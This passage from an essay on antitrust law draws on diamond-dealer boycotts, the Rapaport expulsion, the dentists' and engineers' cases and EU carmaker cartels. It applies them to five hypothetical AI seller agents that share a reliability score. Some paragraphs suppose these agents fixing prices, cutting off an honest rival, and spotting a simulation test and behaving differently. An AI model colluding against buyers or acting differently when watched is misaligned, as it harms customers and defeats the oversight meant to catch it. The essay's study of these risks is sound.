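Fishermen may still agree to catch less than a public limit allows. In New Zealand, associations of quota owners can require their members to leave part of their quota uncaught. Holland reports that they sometimes do so to avoid a lasting cut in the official limit, but also to set the catch at the level that earns them most. A larger stock may be cheaper to fish, so they may not be trying to raise prices. Someone should still check such reductions on buyers' behalf.

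### Why a score is not a fishery

The five laptop sellers have less excuse for a price agreement than the fishermen had. Protecting a fish stock can unavoidably raise the price of fish. The laptop sellers can stop faking reviews and hiding returns without selling fewer laptops, and may sell more if buyers trust the score again, so a $400 price floor would be a separate agreement.

Honesty can still cost money. If a seller has to spend $15 to test each laptop properly, the laptop's price may rise by about that much. The U.S. Department of Justice considered a similar problem when clothing and footwear companies, unions and human rights groups proposed a voluntary code on working conditions. Monitors would check the companies that followed the code, and those companies could advertise that they did. The code's rules on wages and hours might raise costs, but labour typically made up less than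 3% of the retail price of clothes from American sweatshops. Even doubling labour costs would add less than $1.20 to the price of a $40 shirt. The department accepted the code, partly because it could give buyers useful information.

The laptop sellers wouldn't need to agree on a price, just as the companies didn't need to agree on what a shirt should cost. Each seller could decide how much of the $15 to pass on to buyers, and one that found a cheaper way to test could undercut the rest.

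A price floor could make the score harder to protect, because it raises the profit on each sale won by cheating. Suppose each laptop costs a seller $340. A fake review that wins one extra sale earns the seller $20 at a price of $360, but $60 at the $400 floor. Adler recognises this problem in fisheries, where members have more to gain from cheating the better the group controls the catch. Sellers might argue that thin profits drive them to cheat, as Adler argues about fishermen, and a price floor does give them more future profit to lose. But sellers who claim to need one should have to show that it wouldn't make the score harder to protect.

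An honest score might also reduce sales. Once buyers can see which laptops are likely to fail, sellers may stop offering the worst ones, and the rest may become more expensive. This resembles the shift away from small shrimp, but here buyers cause the change by refusing bad laptops, and sellers don't have to agree on a quantity.

An agreement to limit orders is harder to judge. Sellers that take on too much work deliver late, so the five might each agree to accept only 200 orders a month "to protect the score". This would keep their scores high without making them more informative. If a seller takes more orders than it can handle, its score ought to fall so that buyers know to go elsewhere.

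The fishermen's other restriction, keeping people out, is harder to forbid among sellers who share a score, because they may need some way to exclude a persistent cheat. But they might also use it against sellers who haven't cheated. The association left Manaka's boat off the list, though nothing in Fee's account suggests that he had overfished or broken a conservation rule.

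## Diamond dealers and the boycott as a penalty

The easiest way for sellers who share a score to punish a cheat is to stop dealing with it, since they can't seize its goods or send it to prison. The laptop sellers, for example, would refuse to refer customers to it. Antitrust law calls an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone a *group boycott*, and the Supreme Court has often held group boycotts illegal per se. So even if a rule against fake reviews is lawful, the boycott used to enforce it could be illegal.

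In *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, the law professor Barak Richman (2009) examines a trade that relies on this penalty. The New York Diamond Dealers Club has about 1,800 members, most of them middlemen who buy from diamond producers and sell to jewellers. They trade with each other constantly, often on credit, and rarely go to court.

### How the club punishes a default

A dealer who buys on credit takes the stones at once and pays later, commonly after 30 or 60 days. According to *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992), cutting a stone takes roughly that long. A buyer who decides not to pay can put the diamonds in a pocket and leave the country. Diamonds are nearly impossible to trace and fetch a high price anywhere, so a court may find neither the buyer nor the stones.

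Suing a buyer who stays in New York isn't much better. A judgment could take three years, and courts rarely compensate sellers for deals they missed because their money was tied up. Many dealers have so little spare cash that one large unpaid debt could make them default on their own debts.

So members promise to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who are fellow dealers. The arbitrators rule within ten days of a hearing, and the loser can appeal to five arbitrators who did not hear the case. If the loser pays promptly, the club keeps the case secret. If the loser has not paid after ten working days, the club posts the dealer's picture and the unpaid award on the wall and tells diamond exchanges around the world. It can also suspend or expel the dealer.

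Members avoid trading with a known defaulter, though the club's rules allow it, because a dealer who does so loses standing too. Most members also come from observant Jewish communities, whose synagogues give honours only to respected people. And most work in family businesses and hope to pass on a good name, so even a dealer about to retire has a reason to pay. This solves a common problem with cooperation, which is that people often have less reason to keep their word when they expect no future dealings. An AI agent about to be replaced has no heirs, so the laptop sellers would have to attach the record of cheating to the business rather than the agent.

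Bernstein reports that the arbitrators suspend members more often than they expel them, because an expelled dealer may feel there is nothing left to lose by fighting the club in court. An expelled dealer can reapply after two years, but there is usually a waiting list, and few get back in this way.

### Richman's case against the per se rule

The closest precedent, *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), goes against the dealers. Members of an association refused to sell to shops that also bought from competitors who copied their designs. The Supreme Court would not consider whether the boycott was reasonable, and added that it would have been illegal even if every state had outlawed copying. Dealers who shun a defaulter are likewise punishing a wrong that is for the courts to deal with.

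The Court has since become somewhat more lenient. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it declined to apply the per se rule to a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, but it kept the rule for groups with market power or control over something competitors need. The club may be such a group, because Richman writes that its members handle more than 95% of the diamonds imported into the United States. Bernstein's earlier figures are about 80% for rough stones and only 15–20% for polished ones, so the club's power may depend on which market a court looks at.

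Richman argues that the per se rule shouldn't apply to the dealers' boycotts, because it is meant for practices that almost always restrict competition. The threat of a boycott lets dealers sell on credit to people who could easily rob them, and without it they would trade less.

Diamond dealers could manage without the boycott, but Richman thinks the alternatives are worse. Courts can't recover stolen diamonds. A single large company could supervise its staff closely enough to prevent theft, as mining companies do, but salaried employees would have less reason to look for the buyer who will pay the most for a particular diamond. A court that applied the rule of reason could compare the boycott with these alternatives and allow it if it was the most efficient option.

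Richman concedes that the boycott has serious drawbacks. Dealers can use it to shut out more efficient newcomers as well as thieves, to pursue aims unrelated to trade, or to enrich the club's leaders at outsiders' expense. The system is also largely closed to people without family or community ties to existing dealers, which keeps out talent and new ideas.

Richman considers these costs bearable in the diamond trade, partly because so many dealers would find it hard to collude, and partly because jewellers can also get stones through other exchanges and online sellers. Nearly 2,000 dealers would struggle to keep to an agreed price, but their number is less of a safeguard against expulsions, which need only a vote of the board.

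Richman also takes the centuries-long survival of Jewish diamond networks as a sign that they work better than their rivals. That argument is weaker now that dealers have lost trust in one another and in the industry's arbitration, as Richman (2017) describes in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*.

### German goods and a Texan's diamond

In 1949 the club's board resolved to post the names of members who dealt in German goods, much as it posted the names of defaulters. More than 80% of the members were refugees from the Low Countries or relatives of Nazi victims. In June 1952 the government sued the club and a smaller New York exchange, the Diamond Center. The club answered that its members were expressing their horror at genocide, but in 1953 it changed its plea to no contest. The final judgment, which the U.S. Department of Justice has published, ordered both organisations to amend their by-laws.

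A dealer who bought German stones and paid for them on time had cheated nobody, and shunning that dealer didn't make anyone's contract safer. The members are easy to sympathise with, but Richman points out that a court would reach the same result today, because a moral purpose doesn't excuse a group boycott.

The most recent of Richman's three disputes is about who gets to judge. In 2002 Brett Stettner, a jeweller from Texas, left a 25.4-carat diamond worth at least $1.5 million with Boruch Twersky, a club member who was to help cut it. Twersky then refused to return it, claiming it as collateral for about $200,000 of other diamonds. Stettner said he had received less than $82,000 worth and had never offered the stone as collateral.

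Stettner didn't belong to the club, but he had signed an agreement to use its arbitration when he visited. When he sued in 2006, Twersky argued that only the club could hear the case. The club's chairman, who had a separate disagreement with Stettner, testified for Twersky. The court decided it could hear the case and ordered the diamond's return.

Nobody boycotted Stettner, so we can learn little from the case about when a boycott is fair. But it shows why an outsider might not want a panel of dealers to judge their dispute with a dealer. A buyer with a faulty laptop would have the same worry if the five sellers judged complaints about the score.

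### The dealer who published prices

In 1978 Martin Rapaport, a diamond dealer, began publishing a weekly list of diamond prices by size and cut. Richman says the prices came from the previous week's sales at the club, while Bernstein says they were Rapaport's own estimates of a high asking price, usually 15–30% above what dealers really paid. Either way, jewellers could now better estimate what a wholesaler had paid for a stone. Many dealers subscribed, and many complained that the prices were too low.

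In December 1981, lawyers for unnamed dealers asked the FTC to investigate Rapaport for fixing prices through the list. FTC staff found no evidence of a conspiracy and closed the matter in June 1982. That same month, Rapaport harshly criticised diamond investment firms in a trade magazine. Prominent club members ran many of these firms. The board expelled Rapaport under a by-law against any statement that "in the Board's sole judgment and discretion" reflected badly on a member's integrity.

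Pressure also came from outside the club. A Jewish religious court ordered Rapaport to stop publishing the list and threatened to excommunicate him. He received death threats, including one phoned in from a matzah factory in Brooklyn.

Rapaport sued the club in a New York state court, demanding readmission and $55 million. In February 1984 the FTC opened an investigation, this time into whether the club and its members had obstructed the publication of prices. The dispute settled in early 1986. The club took Rapaport back and left the list alone, and the FTC ended its investigation. Later that year Rapaport became a director of the club.

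Richman cites a 1983 opinion in the lawsuit for some of these facts, but neither Richman nor Bernstein reports a ruling on whether the expulsion was lawful. The settlement shows what the club would accept under pressure from a lawsuit and a federal investigation, but not what a court would have allowed.

### Trust or margins?

The club did have a reason to restrict what members said about one another. In a trade that depends on reputation, a false accusation can ruin an honest dealer. One member who had mislaid a stone accused another of stealing it, then found it and apologised. The arbitrators still ordered him to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

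Yet that dealer had made a false accusation of theft and seems to have kept his membership, while Rapaport lost his for criticising how some firms did business. Bernstein says the real reason for the expulsion was the price list. Dealers had complained to the FTC about the list six months before the magazine article appeared, which fits this explanation.

They had money at stake. Bernstein explains that price lists and certificates grading each stone made the market for polished diamonds more competitive. The De Beers cartel still set the price of most rough diamonds, so as polished prices fell, the manufacturers who cut the stones earned smaller margins.

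A cleverer defence of the club, close to the one Adler makes for the fishermen's minimum prices, is that dealers' margins protect trust. If a dealer earns $100,000 a year and values a dollar earned next year at 90 cents today, the dealer's future trade is worth $100,000 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $900,000. The dealer would therefore lose by giving up that trade to steal $500,000 of stones bought on credit. If a price list halves the dealer's profit, the future trade is worth only $450,000, and stealing the stones becomes profitable.

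But sellers could respond by limiting the dealer's credit to $400,000 or asking for collateral. And if the club may punish anything that reduces its members' future profits, it may punish a dealer for charging less, so the defence would justify a price floor as easily as it justifies expelling Rapaport.

A better complaint is that Rapaport dealt in diamonds while publishing their prices, so he could have profited from wrong prices. The FTC's staff considered this and thought it very unlikely that Rapaport could monopolise the market, partly because other price services had appeared. Dealers who thought the list was inaccurate could have published better figures. On this evidence, the expulsion looks much more like an attempt to protect margins than to protect trust.

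Bernstein takes some comfort from the outcome. Rapaport hadn't broken any contracts and the market valued the list, so the club couldn't drive him out. Richman is rightly less comforted, because Rapaport got back in only after more than three years, a lawsuit and a federal investigation. A new dealer without a popular newsletter might have given up.

Dealers can also put pressure on a publisher without a club. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Rapaport cut list prices by an average of 7%. Hundreds of companies, organising through Instagram, removed their diamonds from Rapaport's online trading platform, according to National Jeweler's *Companies Pull Goods off RapNet in Droves After Price Cut* (2020). Trading had almost stopped, so they could argue that there were too few sales to justify such a large change. Rapaport kept the cut but promised to publish less often and to set up an advisory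 board. By June he had dropped both plans, according to National Jeweler's *The Rap Price List Is Now Weekly Again* (2020).

### What triggers the penalty

The club used much the same machinery against defaulters, importers of German goods and a publisher of prices. To judge an exclusion, one therefore has to look past the machinery and ask:

- What conduct triggers exclusion, and can someone outside the group check that it happened?
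- Does the accused get a hearing before people who have no stake in the result, and is there a way back?
- Could the group exclude a seller that has cheated nobody, but charges less or tells buyers something true?

A dealer who ignores an arbitration award has failed to pay a definite sum, and can usually avoid the penalty by paying that sum. The hearing is less satisfactory because the judges are other dealers, but when both parties are members, neither is an outsider. Rapaport's expulsion does badly on the first question and worse on the last. It does badly on the first because a board with "sole judgment and discretion" can expel a member for almost any remark.

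The last question should count most. Even a fair hearing wouldn't have helped Rapaport if the rule allowed the club to expel people for publishing prices. The Mississippi shrimpers also had clear rules, and they used them to enforce minimum prices.

Suppose one of the five laptop sellers receives 30 glowing ratings from accounts opened on the same day. The other four suspect that it is ordering from itself, which their agreement forbids. They send their evidence to the marketplace, which can compare payment details, and the accused seller has ten days to reply. If the marketplace confirms the fraud, the four stop referring customers to that seller for three months, and start again once the fake ratings are gone. Meanwhile, the seller can keep selling at any price it likes. This exclusion seems permissible. Buyers lose very little by it, and other sellers learn that faking ratings can lose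 them referrals.

In another month, a different seller cuts its price to $350 and starts publishing an accurate weekly table of what all five sellers charge and how often each seller's laptops come back faulty. The other four cut off referrals to it under a rule against "conduct that undermines confidence in the score".

This exclusion is suspect for the same reasons as in Rapaport's case. The rule is so vague that nobody outside the group could say whether the seller broke it. The table may well reduce confidence in the score, but only by telling buyers something the score left out. If a figure in the table were wrong, the others could ask for a correction.

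Real cases would probably be less clear. The seller charging $350 might also have cancelled three late orders to protect its score, which breaks a good rule. If a seller charging $400 had cancelled twelve and kept its referrals, the rule would look like a pretext. An observer who read only the cases that ended in punishment would miss this, so the group would also have to record the breaches it let pass.

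The laptop sellers also need a boycott less than the diamond dealers do. Courts can't reliably recover a stolen diamond, but a marketplace can delete fake ratings and suspend the seller that bought them. By Richman's reasoning, which compares a boycott with the alternatives, the sellers should often just give the marketplace their evidence. They have the strongest case for imposing their own penalty when the marketplace can't verify the gaming, but that is also when a wrongly accused seller would find it hardest to clear itself.

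The marketplace could test AI sellers in a way that nobody could have tested the diamond dealers, by copying the agents into a simulation, adding an honest seller that charges $350, and seeing whether the others cut it off. Tran and Yu similarly forced a price cut in a copied market. If the agents didn't cut the honest seller off, that would be only moderately reassuring, because they might have detected the test.

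## Dentists and carmakers who agreed to withhold information

The laptop seller with the table of fault rates lost its referrals because it told buyers something true. Rapaport was expelled for much the same reason, though no court ever ruled on the expulsion. Courts have ruled several times on other competitors who agreed to limit what buyers could learn. Those competitors usually argued that the limits were good for buyers, and sometimes the argument had some merit.

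### X-rays in Indiana

In the 1970s, American dental insurers began to limit their payments to the cost of the cheapest adequate treatment. They asked dentists to send any X-rays with the claim form so that they could judge what was adequate. A clerk approved the simple claims and passed doubtful ones to a dentist who worked for the insurer.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) describes how dentists in Indiana resisted insurers' requests for X-rays. The Indiana Dental Association, which included about 85% of the state's dentists, persuaded many of them to pledge not to send any. Insurers had to pay to send reviewers to dentists' offices or give up checking claims. When the association began to worry about antitrust law, a smaller group of dentists formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists, which required its members to refuse the requests.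 The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

The federation said it was protecting patients. It argued that X-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis, so an insurer that relied on them might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed. In 1974, one of its founders had told dentists more frankly that "the name of the game is money".

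The Court unanimously ruled against the federation. The dentists had no evidence that any insurer had made a medically wrong decision, and only a licensed dentist could recommend refusing a claim. Insurers also had some reason to care about patients, because they competed for the unions and employers that bought their policies.

But the Court objected mainly to the kind of argument the federation was making, which was that customers would make bad choices if they got the information they wanted. The Sherman Act is based on the opposite assumption. Even if the X-rays had been useless, the dentists had no right to decide that for their customers. Insurers who found that checking X-rays cost more than it saved would presumably have stopped asking for them.

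The appeals court faulted the FTC for not defining the market, not proving that the federation had power in it, and not showing that patients or insurers had paid more. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that market power matters because it indicates that an agreement *could* do harm, so there is less need to measure it once actual harm has been shown. In this case, the harm was that insurers around Anderson and Lafayette had for years been unable to get X-rays that dentists in other states readily sent. The FTC also didn't have to prove that prices had risen, because customers who can't find out whether a purchase is worth its cost can't put much pressure on the price.

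This reasoning would also count against the laptop sellers if they agreed to leave battery failures out of the returns data. Buyers could ignore a figure that didn't help them, so the sellers would have a weak excuse if they said that raw failure rates confuse buyers, some of whom run their laptops flat every day and then blame the seller. The sellers' pact would be worse than the dentists' in one respect, because laptop buyers would see a score that looked complete, whereas the insurers knew they weren't getting the X-rays and could send someone to look at them.

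### Engineers who would not quote a price

The Court took its main principle from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to give a client price information until the client had chosen an engineer. The client could then negotiate a fee, and try another engineer if the talks failed, but could not compare prices beforehand. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

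The society argued that bidding was dangerous. It takes more work to design an economical structure than a wasteful one, and an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to skimp.

The figures in the case make this more plausible than it may sound. Engineers' fees came to about 5% of construction costs, but their work determined 50–80% of those costs. On a $10 million building, the fee would be about $500,000. If bidding cut it by a fifth, the client would save $100,000. But if the engineer hurried the design and added 2% to the costs that depend on it, the client would pay an extra $100,000 to $160,000, even if the building was safe.

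The trial court never investigated whether bidding had led to worse engineering, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, a court considers only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not every sensible argument for it. The society's safety defence worked only if the ban on bidding kept fees up, so in making it the society came close to admitting the offence. Any client could do the sum above and choose an engineer by reputation, and any engineer could decline to quote before understanding the job. But the engineers couldn't lawfully agree to make that choice for every client. Congress can exempt an industry that really is unsuited to competition.

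This rule is severe because a court may have to strike down an agreement without asking whether people will be less safe. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but didn't want to suggest that every ethical rule with an overall anticompetitive effect was illegal.

The Court did accept that a profession may have rules against deception, and said the society could ask the trial court to permit a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. For the laptop sellers, a rule that every advertised price must include delivery would be much closer to that narrower rule than a $400 minimum price would be. It would stop a seller from listing a laptop at $320 and adding $60 at the checkout, but leave each seller free to charge whatever it likes.

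### The California dentists' rule on advertising

A narrower rule of this kind reached the Court in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). Of the rules in these cases, it most resembles a norm against gaming. The association had about 19,000 members, including three-quarters of the dentists practising in California, and its code forbade advertising that was "false or misleading in any material respect". Local dental societies checked applicants' advertisements and watched for breaches by members. A member who wouldn't change an advertisement could be censured, suspended or expelled after a hearing.

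Nobody objected to the rule as written, but the association had also issued advice on what it meant. An advertised price had to be exact, without phrases such as "as low as". A dentist who offered a discount had to state the normal fee for each service, the reduction and how long the discount would last. The association said claims about quality were "likely to be false or misleading" because nobody could measure them.

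The FTC found that this advice had turned a ban on deception into a ban on most advertising of low prices and good service. It treated the restrictions on advertising discounts as illegal per se, like price-fixing, and ordered the association to stop imposing "broad categorical bans" on truthful advertisements, while leaving it free to police false ones. The appeals court thought the per se rule went too far but upheld the order after a brief analysis, known as a *quick look*. The Supreme Court then split five to four over whether that analysis was too brief.

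Justice Souter wrote for the majority that the harm to patients wasn't obvious enough to condemn the restrictions after a quick look, though he didn't conclude that the restrictions were good for patients. Patients know much less about dentistry than dentists do, and may be unable to tell whether a filling failed because of bad work or, in Souter's example, a very tough walnut. An advertisement that lists the old and new price of each service may therefore be more believable than one that promises 20% off everything. If vague promises often turn out to be false, patients may stop trusting any discount, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Souter also criticised the appeals court for treating fewer advertisements as a reduction in output, since the product was dental care, not advertising.

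Souter wrote that all this might be wrong but was plausible. A court should therefore have established why the restrictions were likely to reduce competition before expecting the association to defend them with evidence.

Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, noted that in enforcing its rule the association had objected to "reasonable fees quoted in advance", a one-year guarantee on all dental work, and "gentle dentistry in a caring environment", apparently without asking whether the claims were true. One witness said that an advertisement for an across-the-board discount that met every requirement would probably have filled two pages of the telephone book. Dentists have less reason to charge low prices or treat patients gently if they can't advertise that they do.

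Breyer accepted that a ban on some truthful claims might be justified if it was the only way to stop false ones. But the association had made almost no effort to separate the two. Banning all advertising always stops false advertising, and Breyer didn't think that could count as a defence. He also thought the association was large enough for its rules to matter. More than 90% of the dentists in one part of California were members, and a new dentist had to spend $75,000 to $100,000 to open an office.

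Souter and Breyer both thought that competitors may forbid deception and that bans on clearly verifiable claims are suspect, but they disagreed about whether dentists' claims were verifiable. Breyer seems more convincing about this association, because a patient can easily check whether a dentist honours a one-year guarantee. But Souter is more convincing about the general danger of a quick look, which could condemn a rule that makes advertising more trustworthy simply because the rule also reduces the amount of advertising.

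The case went back to the appeals court, which decided in 2000 that the FTC hadn't proved enough harm. The FTC voted 5–0 not to appeal and dismissed the complaint, so no court settled whether patients had been better or worse off under the association's advice. Some commissioners warned they would still act against associations whose restrictions were likely to harm competition, and the FTC encouraged associations to discuss their rules with its staff.

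### How a US court decides

These cases show most of the method that US courts use. The per se rule is the quickest way to decide a case. The Supreme Court wouldn't extend it to the Indiana dentists, although their refusal looked rather like a group boycott. The Court has been slow to condemn per se either the rules of professional associations or practices whose economic effect isn't immediately clear.

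A quick look is the next shortest form of review. A court can use it when "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" would expect the agreement to hurt customers. The challenger doesn't have to study the market, and the defendants must justify the agreement at once. They might still win with a good justification, which they couldn't do under the per se rule.

Otherwise the court applies the full rule of reason, in which the burden of proof moves back and forth. In *Ohio v. American Express*, the Court described it in three steps:

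1. The challenger shows that the agreement substantially harms competition. It can do this directly, as the FTC did with the missing X-rays, or by showing that the defendants have market power and explaining how the agreement is likely to cause harm.
2. The defendants show that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making advertisements more believable.
3. The challenger shows that the defendants could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

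When nobody has good evidence, the burden of proof can decide a case. If no one has measured whether vague discounts mislead patients, the association loses on Breyer's view, because it relied on that claim and didn't support it. The FTC loses on Souter's view, because the association's claim is plausible and the FTC hasn't yet shown that the rule does harm. But Souter didn't want courts to treat the categories as rigid, and asked for "an enquiry meet for the case". In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), about payments to student athletes, the Court repeated his advice to look at a restraint's "circumstances, details, and logic". Courts still quote that phrase, as a citation database's entry for *California Dental Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1999) shows.

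Defendants can often avoid the per se rule by showing that a restriction is an *ancillary restraint*, meaning that it is subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and reasonably necessary to it. The idea predates the Sherman Act. In the English case *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area that the bakery served. The court upheld the promise because buyers would pay little for a bakery if the old baker could open another one next door and take back the customers. But in 1898 Judge Taft, later Chief Justice, rejected the argument that competitors may agree on a price as long as it is reasonable, because their agreement wasn't ancillary to anything.

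The laptop sellers' ban on fake reviews could be ancillary to their joint score, because the score would mean little without the ban. They could run the score equally well at any laptop price, so the $400 price floor could not be ancillary to it.

Over-broad rules tend to fail at the last step, on less restrictive alternatives. In *Alston*, the Court warned judges against striking down an agreement merely because they can imagine a slightly milder one. But a group that bans every quality claim has an obvious alternative, which is to ask for evidence.

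### When the state lets competitors regulate themselves

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) explains how much official approval sellers would need to avoid all this.

Antitrust law doesn't stop US states from restricting competition. North Carolina had chosen to regulate dentistry through a board of eight. Its members were six practising dentists elected by other dentists, a hygienist, and a member of the public. By 2003, non-dentists had begun to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about any risk to customers.

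The board put one of its dentists in charge of an investigation, and the hygienist and the member of the public took no part in it. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls that had whitening kiosks. The law didn't specify whether whitening counted as dentistry, but the whiteners stopped offering the service. The FTC later found a good deal of evidence that it was safe.

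The board claimed the state's immunity from antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by competitors has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision, not just the procedure. It must have the power to veto or change the decision, must actually decide whether to use that power, and can't itself compete in the market. North Carolina had an independent commission that reviewed the board's formal rules, but the commission never saw the letters because the board had sent them instead of making a rule.

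The Court was concerned that people who regulate their own trade can confuse their interests with the public's without noticing. It didn't accuse the dentists of bad faith. An AI agent whose goal is its owner's profit might likewise sincerely conclude that a rival's cheaper laptops are dangerous to buyers.

An online marketplace isn't a state, so its approval would give the laptop sellers no immunity. But the Court's requirements are a good test of whether a marketplace really oversees the sellers. If the marketplace can overturn any penalty the group imposes but looks at none of the 60 imposed in a year, it could have supervised the group and didn't. The marketplace might also sell refurbished laptops itself, as some large marketplaces do with other goods, which would make it a competitor.

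### Carmakers who kept quiet about recycling

European carmakers restricted information in private, whereas the dentists and engineers in the United States did so fairly openly, in codes and membership rules. On 1 April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined 15 carmakers and their trade association, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million* reports that Mercedes-Benz escaped a fine of €35 million because it had revealed the cartel, and that all the companies admitted taking part. The largest fines were about $138 million for Volkswagen, $88 million for Renault and Nissan, and $81 million for Stellantis, according to Recycling Today's *EU levies ELV recycling fines against 15 automakers*.

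Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025) reports that the cartel lasted from May 2002 to September 2017 and that ACEA organised meetings and contacts between its members. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) describes two agreements between the carmakers, one not to pay dismantlers for recycling old cars, and the other not to promote how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material a new one contained. The Commission concluded that the carmakers wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, and so reduce the pressure on each company to do more than the law required.

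On the same day, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded a parallel case with fines of more than £77 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) also treats the advertising of recycling as part of the offence.

The carmakers needed an agreement because silence is hard to maintain without one. Suppose five of them make cars that are 86%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94% recyclable, and buyers know these figures but not which car each belongs to. If nobody advertises their figure, buyers assume that each car is about average, at 90%. The maker of the 94% car therefore gains by advertising. Buyers then assume that the remaining cars average 89%, so the maker of the 92% car gains by advertising too. The average among the rest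 falls to 88%, then to 87%, until only the maker of the worst car is silent and buyers know it. Economists call this *unravelling*. It happens only if buyers believe the advertisements and care about recyclability, and the carmakers can prevent it by all agreeing to say nothing.

The company with the most recyclable car gives up the most in such a pact, as would the seller of the best laptop. It may accept because the pact also spares it the cost of staying ahead. If buyers can't see which car is 94% recyclable, no carmaker has to spend money reaching 96%. A comparison of today's prices would miss the harm from this lost improvement. If the laptop sellers all hid their battery failures, buyers in later years would also get worse batteries than they otherwise would have.

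The fines covered the dismantlers as well as the advertising, so they don't show how seriously the Commission took the silence alone. But its vice-president, Teresa Ribera, singled out the silence, saying in EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* that the Commission won't tolerate cartels that "suppress customer awareness" of greener products. Because every company settled, none argued in court that the silence had helped buyers.

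The European Union has since also turned to regulation. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* (2026) sets requirements for designing cars that are easier to reuse and recycle. The provisional deal that led to it included binding targets for recycled material in new vehicles, according to the European Parliament's *Circular economy*. A legal minimum protects buyers from the worst cars, but a carmaker still needs another reason to exceed it.

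### The emissions decision of 2021

Some of the same companies had already agreed to compete less on how clean their cars were. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler (now Mercedes-Benz), which again escaped a fine by reporting it. All three were developing a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car use more of the liquid between refills, and so clean its exhaust better. From 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated the size of the tanks and how far a car should be able to travel between refills, and shared assumptions about how much liquid it would use.

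The Commission objected that the carmakers could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but had assured one another that they wouldn't compete to do so. They hadn't fixed prices, and the Commission didn't say that the agreement caused the cars to break emissions limits. It was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based solely on a restriction of technical development.

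Both decisions concerned agreements that would have made it hard for a buyer to find a cleaner car. In the recycling case, a carmaker could build a better car but had promised not to tell anyone, while in the emissions case the companies had promised one another not to build it.

The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation on emissions was acceptable, including agreeing on the shape of the tank's filler neck, discussing quality standards for the liquid, and jointly developing a software platform for dosing it. A driver benefits if every pump fits every car, and a common filler neck doesn't stop any carmaker from fitting a larger tank. The laptop sellers could likewise agree on what counts as a late delivery, but they shouldn't agree on how many of their deliveries will be late. A shared definition helps buyers, who can't compare five scores if each seller defines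 lateness differently.

### Article 101 and the guidelines on standards

The Commission based both decisions on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between businesses, decisions by their associations, and looser coordination called concerted practices, if they may affect trade between member states and have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. An agreement restricts competition *by object* if it is harmful by its nature, as price-fixing is, and the Commission then doesn't have to prove its effects. For other agreements, the Commission must show actual or likely effects.

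This resembles the US division between the per se rule and the rule of reason, but in Europe even an agreement that is restrictive by object can in theory be saved. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
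- It doesn't let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The parties have to prove all four conditions, which price-fixers can almost never do. The second is useful for judging a shared metric because it requires sellers to show what *buyers* gained. Of the two agreements in the repeated game, only the one to keep the score honest would pass.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally fall outside Article 101(1) if anyone in the affected market can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that doesn't meet these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the Commission will look at its effects, including whether members remain free to develop alternatives. The Commission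 regards a standard as a restriction by object if it is part of a wider agreement to shut out competitors.

A chapter on environmental and social standards adds that competitors may bind themselves to a minimum standard only if each remains free to exceed it. The carmakers would have failed this condition.

It probably matters little that a ban on fake reviews is compulsory for its members, even though this may seem to break the condition that nobody is obliged to comply. EU consumer law already forbids fake reviews, so sellers who agree to obey it give up no lawful way of competing.

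### A rule about approved scores

Suppose the five laptop sellers, who make 80% of the marketplace's refurbished laptop sales, now run the reliability score themselves. They adopt a rule that no seller may advertise a score the group has not approved.

One seller tests 20 laptops that it picked itself and asks to advertise them as "98% reliable". Another, ranked third, pays an outside laboratory to test the batteries of 200 of its laptops, chosen at random by the laboratory. They last seven hours on average, compared with five for the top-ranked seller's, and the third-ranked seller asks to advertise this. The group refuses both requests under the same rule, which stops the first seller from misleading buyers but also stops the second from telling them something useful.

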